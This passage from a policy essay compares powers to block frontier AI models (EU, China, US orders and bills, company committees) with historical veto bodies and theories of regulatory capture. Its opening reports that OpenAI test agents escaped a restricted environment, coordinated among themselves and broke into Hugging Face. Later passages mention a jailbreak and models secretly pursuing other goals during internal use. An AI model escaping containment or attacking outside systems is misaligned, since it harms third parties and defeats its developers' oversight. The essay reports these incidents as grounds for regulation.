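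Insiders also know less than this defence assumes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to its tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the break-in, and realised this only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

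OpenAI's employees had much of the relevant information but did not understand what it meant. Nobody outside the company knows whether they told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation, which is a sensible use of it. But the models did the damage during testing, before OpenAI released them, so a committee that waited for a release decision would have been too late to prevent it.

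## Government powers to block a frontier AI model

A government can make a refusal binding on every developer, including those that would never appoint their own safety committee. As of early December 2026, the main AI powers took different approaches. China requires companies to obtain clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. The European Union lets them launch and can order a model off the market afterwards. The United States has no law requiring approval, but in June 2026 officials used export controls to force two leading models offline.

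### The EU's power to restrict or recall a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and none of them requires the developer to wait for permission.

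The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge an order in the EU's courts but must normally comply in the meantime unless the judges suspend it.

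A panel of independent scientists advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission then decides whether to evaluate the model and what to do about the results. It also chooses the panel's members. The panel is therefore advisory, but unlike the FDA's drug committees, it can raise a problem that nobody has referred to it.

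No restriction or recall appears to have followed in the first four months. That is a short time, because an authority has to evaluate a model before it can justify removing it. A recall would come too late for a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot retrieve the copies. These powers concern models on the EU market, so they are poorly suited to preventing an accident during a company's own tests, such as the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

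### China's filing before a public launch

The Chinese government can veto public launches of generative AI services. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers consumer chatbots. Officials test the product, and the company must wait for them to accept the filing. The rules do not cover research or tools that a company uses only internally.

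The regulator reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. It publishes only the names of services that pass, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate.

The technical standard behind the assessment lists 31 risks in five groups, including discrimination, breaches of commercial law, infringements of people's rights and content that violates "core socialist values". A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. In two separate question sets, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing the review with a chatbot that avoids every political subject.

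Hundreds of filings in China show that a government can review AI products before launch without closing down the industry. But the tests focus on what a chatbot says. They are much less informative about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or act against its developer's instructions, the dangers that most American and European proposals address. The Chinese government also uses its approval power to control political speech, which confirms a common fear about such powers.

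### American testing by agreement

The U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models with the developers' consent. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Under these agreements, the center's staff can examine a model before and after release but have no power to block it.

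The White House was then considering a stronger system. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but declined hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. He signed a reduced version on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directed officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are powerful enough to qualify. A developer may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such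 as operators of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the section on this framework does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a major developer might decline to take part, that the criteria might cover too few models, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, a model dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology might never qualify.

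Officials completed the framework by the deadline of 1 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day officials were to brief the companies, and that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish them. The framework was still secret on 6 October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable for tests of hacking ability. But a developer that was not at the briefing could not know what it would be agreeing to, and the public cannot tell whether reviewers have ever asked a company to wait.

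### How export controls took two models offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models already in use, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

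This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, which Sen. Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators are political opponents of the administration, but the Congressional Research Service also records that officials required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. According to the senators, the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which it later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards.

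Officials have also influenced a launch without a public order. On 26 June OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. The senators asked whether officials had threatened companies with export controls to make them change their models, and under what legal authority. They also asked who makes these decisions, what evidence a company can offer in reply and how it can appeal.

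The Anthropic case is the clearest American example of a government stopping a frontier model, and the government acted quickly. But it relied on export law, which concerns foreigners' access to a technology, not its safety. A company that could verify nationality might have kept both models running for Americans, even if they were just as dangerous at home. No independent experts are known to have reviewed the decision, and the government and Anthropic negotiated its end in private. Because no criteria were published, other developers could not learn from the case what would get their own models suspended.

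### The White House accord of 29 September

After a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, the White House again chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

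1. Staff monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that it will hack into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

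The accord created no legal requirement or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. None of the four layers requires a company to let its auditor or its board committee halt a release, so a company could satisfy all of them while leaving that decision to its chief executive.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord left open whether its steps would later become law.

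### The bill that one senator stopped

On the same day, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made outside review compulsory, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected.

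The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new frontier model at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

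Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal law to deal with the growing number of different state rules. He was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that day that the talks had stalled. Cruz's objection blocked only the shortcut, so the Senate could still have debated Warner's bill and passed it by an ordinary vote, though it was about to leave Washington until after the November elections.

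Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act had failed in the same way earlier that month, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

### What California and New York require

State law comes closer than federal law to regulating frontier models, but no state requires developers to get its approval for a model. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers must also publish a report on each new model before releasing it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

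New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

These laws punish a company for hiding a danger or breaking its published promises. A company that honestly describes a serious risk may still release the model, unless its own framework says otherwise. Disclosure can still help a future regulator, because officials with several years of incident reports will know better which dangers to test for. A federal draft called the Great American AI Act would impose much the same duties nationwide, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

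### Proposals for a stronger power

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (summarised in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Under these, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or private testers they had licensed, would examine the model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could then block its release, training or internal use.

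Amodei also wants every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has done. The other two principles concern speed. To prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, the law would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun to observe its own wait, but only for 14 days. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

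The Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), backed by Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, would go furthest. A company would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would define that term and could change the definition as the technology developed. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the secretary would have complete access to the companies' data centres and computer systems. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years.

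Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, would rather leave the government out of the daily work. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he proposes an independent board that would write a safety standard for frontier companies, with auditors to check that each company had followed it. He bases the proposal on international accounting. The profession set up its own standards committee in 1973, and for a quarter of a century it was, in his words, "a club". Then the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the committee became an independent board, with full-time members who gave up their positions at firms. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards.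 More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | If the reviewer does nothing | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's September bill | Release of a new frontier model | AI Safety Board, through enforceable standards | The release apparently goes ahead | Access at least 45 days before release | Not reported |
| Amodei's outline | Training, internal use or release | Government, with its own or licensed testers | Not specified | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next | Through a "well-defined administrative process", with no details reported |
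| Ban Superintelligence Act | Work on "advanced" AI | Secretary of a new department | The work cannot start | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gadinis's standards board | Audit against a written standard | The board sets the standard, auditors check, and the company decides on release | The release apparently goes ahead | Not reported | Not reported |

These plans differ more in what happens when the government fails to act than in the main powers they grant. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, a department with too few staff would stop research by failing to issue permits. Under Warner's bill, the board would have to find a breach of its standards in time to block a model. Amodei's outline requires testing before the government decides, but its effect depends on what happens if the testers have not finished. A company could be stuck for months, or a dangerous model could escape review because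 an agency was short of staff.

The event that triggers these powers matters almost as much. Warner's bill ties the board's access to a release, whereas Amodei's outline and the permit system would both cover earlier work. The drawback of covering earlier work is that regulators would have to judge a model before it was finished, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Fermi 1 when it gave the reactor a construction permit.

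Gadinis's board could not refuse a model, but its standard would give a regulator or a court something definite to enforce, which officials lacked in the Anthropic case. However, accounting standards gained their force because governments required companies to follow them, and the SEC's refusal made the original committee reform. An AI standards board would probably need similar pressure. Its auditors would also have a harder job than accountants, because there is no agreed way to measure the chance that a model will cause a disaster.

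Other bills in Congress fall between these plans. In July Warner introduced another bill, the Secure AI Development Act, which would require companies to give the government access to frontier models but not to fix the problems testers found. The NSA's director would only share guidance with the companies, as the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains. Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

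In the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the FDA's judgement about a drug, but without a clinical trial to base it on. The bill would also require GAO to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the website LessWrong.

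Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects Trump to do so unless a bill has enough Republican support to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of inaction. Republican senator Josh Hawley already supports compulsory testing before release. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto makes this a good moment for a lighter law.

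### Would approval protect the largest companies?

One objection is that leading companies like Anthropic want regulation because it would protect their position, since they can afford lawyers, testers and months of delay and a new competitor cannot. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

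Supporters reply that the rules can be limited to the largest developers. California's heaviest duties, for example, fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups dispute that such exemptions spare them from compliance burdens.

The objection is stronger against some of Amodei's ideas than others. Compulsory testing has a fixed cost, which a rich company can bear more easily, though public funding for the tests would reduce the disadvantage for smaller companies. A waiting period most hurts the company with the strongest model, which could otherwise use that model to extend its lead. A limit on the whole industry's pace could instead keep the companies in their present order. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason to examine each rule separately, but it doesn't show that the risks are imaginary.

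### Who would control the regulator?

Gadinis's main objection to a federal agency is that the president would control it. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the head of almost any agency that might block a model. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A president could use control of the agency to punish a company he disliked, or to clear a dangerous model for one he favoured.

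Amodei would require a defined procedure so that officials cannot make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly warned against overly broad regulatory power while supporting a power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Cruz's independent judges would serve a similar purpose. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would let a company challenge a refusal that had no basis in evidence, though they would not protect an official from dismissal.

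These protections work less well when the government is too lenient. A company that gets permission has no reason to appeal, and members of the public may struggle to get a court to hear them, as opponents of nuclear projects have found. A law could give independent experts the right to see the test results and publish any disagreement before a release. This would let the public see when an approval was political, without giving the experts the final decision.

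Gadinis's private board would be harder for a president to control than the agency, but it could not fully replace the agency. If the board's standards bound every company by law, the private nondelegation doctrine would require a public authority that could overrule the board, and the president could probably dismiss the people who ran that authority.

### Would a veto help China?

Cruz and the Trump administration have argued that the United States is in a race with China and that regulation could make it lose. The objection applies most directly to waiting periods, because Chinese companies would keep working while American ones waited. It is weaker against a test that a developer can run while preparing a launch.

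Amodei replies that the government can slow China down at the same time. It could block exports of chips and the equipment to make them, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and protect American models from theft. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a better one. These measures might preserve the American lead while American companies waited, but they depend on enforcement abroad and China failing to develop alternatives. Amodei has also called for coordination with China on safety and welcomed the White House's steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

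Warner and the other senators who wrote the August letter make the opposite argument. They say that unpredictable orders drive customers to Chinese models, and that clear rules would make American ones more attractive. After the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models, the share price of one Chinese AI developer roughly doubled. The rise reflects investors' expectations and does not measure how many customers switched, and other news may have affected it. Still, the argument makes sense for a business that builds its products on an American model and could lose access overnight. It supports an approval system with known criteria and deadlines over improvised orders, but does not show that such a system would cause no delays.

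A Chinese company must wait for the regulator before releasing a chatbot to the public, but it can keep training stronger models in the meantime. An American law that stopped training or internal use would therefore cause a delay that China's filing system does not.

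## What the bodies that could say no had in common

China's filing rule and the American bills would give governments a veto power that has been tried in other fields since the 1960s. The table lists one body from each of the nine cases and the terms on which it could refuse.

| Body | If it does nothing | Sanction | Private actors covered | Who can override it | Who appoints and removes | Who pays | Source of information | Public record | Ways round it |
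|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine panel (ACIP) | No new vaccine joins the free programme | No public purchase | Most health insurers | CDC director, on insurance coverage | Health secretary, at will | Health department | Working groups' reviews | Public votes | Patients pay for the vaccine |
| Recombinant DNA committee, to 1997 | Experiment waits | Loss of NIH money | Only institutions with NIH money | NIH director | Health officials | NIH | Applicants' data | Public meetings and votes | Work in a private laboratory |
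| Cambridge biosafety committee | No permit | Fines and closure | Everyone in the city | City council, by changing the law | City manager | Permit holders | Plans and inspections | Laboratories' committees send minutes to the city | Move to another town |
| US research ethics boards | Study waits | Study cannot start, or must stop | Federally funded work and FDA-regulated products | Nobody on appeal, but a department head can waive the rules | The institution or company that runs the board | Institutions or clients | Researchers' documents and reports | Refusals unreported | Try another board |
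| US nuclear licensing boards | NRC staff decide alone if no objection gets a hearing | No licence | All commercial reactors | NRC commissioners, then courts | NRC | NRC | Evidence from both sides | Published rulings | None within the US |
| HFEA | Clinic or project waits | Loss of licence, or prison for unlicensed work | All UK clinics and embryo laboratories | Courts, on legal grounds | Health secretary, with narrow grounds for removal | Mostly clinics' fees | Inspections and a treatment register | Approvals and ratings of paid extras | Go abroad |
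| Ireland's data protection regulator | Processing goes ahead | Bans and large fines | Companies with their EU base in Ireland | Courts and the European board | Government, with narrow grounds for removal | State budget | Inquiries and talks with companies | Annual reports, but some promises stay secret | Set up the EU base in another country |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Release goes ahead if management approves | Delay or halt to a release | OpenAI only | Unclear | OpenAI Foundation | Not disclosed | Managers' briefings | No published decisions | Work for a rival developer |
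| European Commission, on AI models | Release goes ahead | Restriction, recall and fines | All general-purpose models on the EU market | EU courts | EU governments and Parliament | EU budget | Documents, tests and scientists' alerts | No known orders so far | Stay out of the EU |

### Features that went with lasting power

The legal source of a veto mattered more than the size of the penalty behind it. Britain's HFEA outlived two government plans to close it because ministers needed Parliament's agreement to move its powers. The NIH director could end the recombinant DNA committee's veto by amending guidelines. The vaccine panel was established by statute, but that did not protect it, because the health secretary could still dismiss its members.

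Protection from dismissal matters most when somebody powerful wants a different decision. The city manager appoints Cambridge's committee and universities appoint many ethics boards, yet these bodies have kept their vetoes for decades. City officials came to see the Cambridge committee as a way to attract companies. Nobody could change national policy by taking over one of about 2,300 ethics boards, but there is much more reason to take over a single national committee.

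Support from applicants also helped. Biogen wanted settled rules in Cambridge, and British embryo researchers preferred licensing to a ban that many MPs supported. But every industry comment on the recombinant DNA committee's approval power favoured ending it. Companies have a reason to defend a veto if approval brings them something, such as a bank loan or calmer neighbours, though the same benefit can make the body too friendly to them.

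Making applicants wait gave a body influence but did not preserve that influence. The recombinant DNA committee used the wait to get safety data from reluctant researchers, but it still lost its veto. Europe dropped most advance checks on data processing in 2018. In both fields, many routine applications had made the wait look wasteful.

Openness, expertise and the source of fees had no clear connection with whether a veto survived, though they may still determine whether it protects anyone. The recombinant DNA committee met in public and lost its veto, while ethics boards meet in private and have kept theirs. Cambridge's original citizen board included nobody who did the research it was judging. The HFEA and the commercial ethics boards both depend on fees and have both lasted, although only the boards have to compete for clients.

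### Why a low refusal rate proves little

Few of these bodies refused much. By mid-2025 the HFEA's committee had approved every mitochondrial donation application it had decided, and only one refusal of a reactor by a US licensing board had survived an appeal. These figures are consistent both with approval given too easily, as critics may argue, and with well-prepared applicants, as defenders may argue.

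Suppose two fields each have 100 planned projects, 30 of them unsafe. One field has a strict reviewing body. Developers there expect it to refuse unsafe projects, so they redesign 15 of the 30 to be safe, drop 10 and file 5 unchanged, which the body refuses. The other field has a lax body, so developers file everything as planned, and the body catches 5 of the 30 unsafe projects.

| | Strict body | Lax body |
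|---|---|---|
| Projects planned | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe as planned | 30 | 30 |
| Made safe before filing | 15 | 0 |
| Dropped before filing | 10 | 0 |
| Applications | 90 | 100 |
| Refusals | 5 | 5 |
| Refusal rate | 5.6% | 5% |
| Unsafe projects that go ahead | 0 | 25 |

The refusal rates are almost the same, but the lax body lets 25 unsafe projects through. The example also favors the strict body by assuming that only unsafe projects disappear. If delays also drove away 10 safe projects, the strict body would receive 80 applications and its refusal rate would rise to 6.3%. Nobody could tell from that small rise that the public had lost 10 useful projects, which is the harm critics of ethics boards complain about.

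In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described how the National Institutes of Health, which then licensed vaccines, worked largely by discussing problems with the manufacturers. The programme produced few formal cases and little or no litigation, so it would have looked idle to anyone who counted only formal decisions. This record is consistent with good regulation, but also with a regulator that agreed to everything.

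To tell a strict body from a lax one, an investigator would need to know what developers planned before they applied. Successive drafts can show whether reviewers' objections changed a plan, as they changed the containment of the Piqua reactor. Sabatier (1977), in *Regulatory Policy-Making*, suggests assessing an agency's decisions by asking whether it normally approves applications as submitted, attaches conditions or denies them. He would also look at how freely it grants exceptions and how it treats companies that disobey.

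Dropped projects are harder to interpret, since developers also give up for lack of money. Investigators can avoid that problem by submitting a fake application they already know is bad. GAO tested three ethics boards this way with a fictitious surgical device and found that one was careless and the other two were more careful. Independent experts could also re-examine a random sample of approved projects, and investigators can use a register like the HFEA's to find out what happened to people afterwards.

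### Does industry acquire its regulators?

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit, and that an industry with enough political power will try to keep out new rivals. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since 1938.

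Stigler also compared the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farms had more lorries and roads were better. They were also looser where railway journeys were longer, because lorries competed less with railways over long distances. He took this as evidence that the limits followed the economic interests of organised groups as well as the condition of the roads.

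His theory fits part of what happened in Cambridge, where Biogen helped write the rules and got rid of the yearly permit review. It also explains why people are suspicious when Anthropic asks for regulation. It fits the recombinant DNA committee badly, since companies wanted that veto to end and did not try to use it against their rivals. Stigler accepted that some regulation burdens industry, and he thought that delay and outsiders' influence limit what an industry can obtain. These allowances make the theory more realistic but harder to refute. Fifty years later, ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, called overclaiming perhaps the article's most notable weakness.

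### Do agencies decay with age?

Bernstein had offered a different explanation in 1955. He thought agencies, as they age, lose public support, become rigid and fall under the influence of the industries they regulate. The lawyer Richard Olney had predicted something similar in 1892, when he advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Later writers often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected.

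*Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978) tested the theory on eight agencies over their whole lifetimes. It found that agencies did not necessarily lose political support as they aged, and that they did not become more captured or more rigid.

Age also explains little in the nine cases. Congressional staff accused the Atomic Energy Commission of putting promotion ahead of regulation while it was still young. Cambridge's committee nearly ran out of members within about two years, and the vaccine panel lasted six decades before one secretary replaced it in a month. The cases better support Bernstein's point about fading public attention. Once the argument in Cambridge died down, the council could repeal its rules by accident without anyone noticing.

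By 1961 Bernstein himself was warning that people believed claims of capture partly because they were repeated. He thought that safety regulators and companies often want the same thing, because "no firm wants to construct an unsafe nuclear reactor". But a company can want to avoid an accident and still accept more risk than its neighbours would. The companies behind Fermi 1 were willing to start building before anyone had settled whether the reactor would be safe.

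### Control through information

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes a kind of capture that can happen even when officials are determined to resist it. A US agency that is writing a rule must consider all the comments it receives, and there is no limit on their length. A well-funded group can submit so much technical material that its opponents drop out because they can no longer afford to read it. Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, adds that this can happen without anyone intending it.

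Her article is about rulemaking, not licences, but it may help explain why opponents of nuclear projects so often fail to get a hearing, since they too must work through long technical documents at their own expense.

The reviewing bodies more often had too little information than too much. For example, researchers did not report some harms in gene transfer trials to NIH. Wagner suggests using panels of scientists or citizens to broaden the range of views an agency hears. These panels would help when an agency receives too much information, but not when a company withholds a bad test result.

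### A stricter standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They define it as a repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, which the industry itself brings about on purpose. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that others can dispute.
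2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Evidence that a company benefited is not enough, because it may have benefited by coincidence or from a rule that also served the public.

No body in the table clearly meets this test. Ireland's data protection regulator comes fairly close, because European law supplies a standard for the public interest and the other authorities repeatedly found its proposals too weak, but there is no proof that the companies caused the weakness. There is much better evidence of deliberate action in the case of the vaccine panel, but a minister took it over, not the vaccine industry. Carpenter and Moss accept that interests other than industry can capture a regulator, but Kennedy's supporters would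 still deny that the change harmed the public.

Such a demanding standard will miss some real capture. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case satisfies it without controversy. Motives are also hard to prove when a regulator and a company negotiate in private. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Sidney Shapiro infers capture more readily. He thinks an abject failure to protect the public where industry had considerable influence suggests a clear case, and he gives the 2010 BP oil spill as an example. The strict standard is fairer for accusing an existing agency, but a legislator designing a new agency can take precautions against capture without proving that the previous one was captured.

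The remedy also depends on how strong the capture is. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it harmful overall. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. If commercial ethics boards are captured at all, GAO's test suggests the capture is weak, because two of the three boards rejected a dangerous plan. Weak capture is a reason to improve the boards rather than abolish them.

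### The limits of nine cases

Nine cases can suggest explanations but not settle them. Most come from fields with well-documented disputes, so they largely exclude bodies that worked quietly and vetoes that governments considered but never granted. The bodies also differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of one feature. Sabatier complained in 1977 that studies of a few decisions at a single agency are a poor basis for generalising, and the same caution applies to Cambridge's one citizen board.

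The American cases are not fully independent, because the vaccine panel, the drug committees and the nuclear safety committee all came under pressure from the same administration in 2025 and 2026. That pressure may reflect one period in American politics more than the design of committees. It is too early to know whether OpenAI's committee and the European Commission's AI powers will last.

### What a law could give an AI regulator

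A legislature could give an AI regulator much of what the stronger bodies had: a legal duty to wait, penalties, and authority over private companies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether US courts would uphold a requirement that companies get approval before training a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or selling access to it. It concludes that the Constitution would probably permit such a requirement but that Congress would have to pass a new law. It also concludes that constitutional protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights.

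Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants strict limits on advanced AI, so the conclusion suits his employer. But he and Mark also identify a serious obstacle in the procedures US agencies must follow, which may be too slow for AI.

Reviewing an AI model could take longer than the gap between releases. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. The government would have had longer than that with each model under Warner's bill. A university ethics board also takes longer on average for a full review, and the NRC has far longer to review a reactor, even under its new deadlines.

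An AI regulator could save time by borrowing from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves the design of an aircraft and then separately approves a factory to build copies of it. The regulator could similarly approve a type of model and examine only important changes, much as NIH stopped sending routine gene transfer trials to its committee. Deciding which changes are important would be difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra has the name of a small update, but OpenAI held it back because it behaved worse than earlier models.

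### Reviewing a model before its release

Many AI rules apply when a company releases a model, but the company may use the model for months before that. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment. They worry most about a company automating its own AI research with a model that is secretly pursuing other goals. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can also harm outsiders.

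Stix and colleagues compared AI with seven other fields, including experimental aircraft, reactor research and new drugs. They thought the best comparisons were dangerous germs and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, because their harm can also spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. They found that these fields restrict who may handle a product inside an organisation, not just who may buy it. They also reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed AI laws and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use. That reading is plausible, but a company facing a penalty would probably challenge it.

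The recombinant DNA committee and the ethics boards also provide a precedent for AI, since scientists needed their approval before starting an experiment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing a similar requirement in stages. At first, companies would tell the government in advance about a large training run. Later they would have to submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually they might need permission, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biology. Training runs suit this approach because they are expensive, slow and require a lot of planning.

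*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that nearly every major regulation is based on the assumption that models improve mainly through more data and computing power in initial training. If the improvement comes from later stages, a threshold based on training runs, like the EU's, could miss a dangerous model. A regulator would then need to measure what models can do, which is harder than measuring how much computing power went into them.

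### Copies, competitors and outside experts

An order to stop can work for a closed model, as the order against Anthropic did, because the model stays on its developer's computers. Refusing an open model is useful only before its weights are published, because after that anyone can download and keep them.

Open models also weaken a refusal that applies only to closed ones. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If that gap persists, blocking a closed model in the United States would delay public access to similar abilities by only a few months, unless open developers also had to stop. That delay could still help a hospital or power company that needs to repair its software, but it would be far shorter than the one Britain imposed on mitochondrial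 donation.

Independent expertise is also harder to find in frontier AI. Cambridge's citizen board could draw on dissenting biologists who lived nearby, but much of the relevant knowledge about AI is inside the companies, and the same evaluator, METR, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make an industry especially prone to capture, and that AI has all three.

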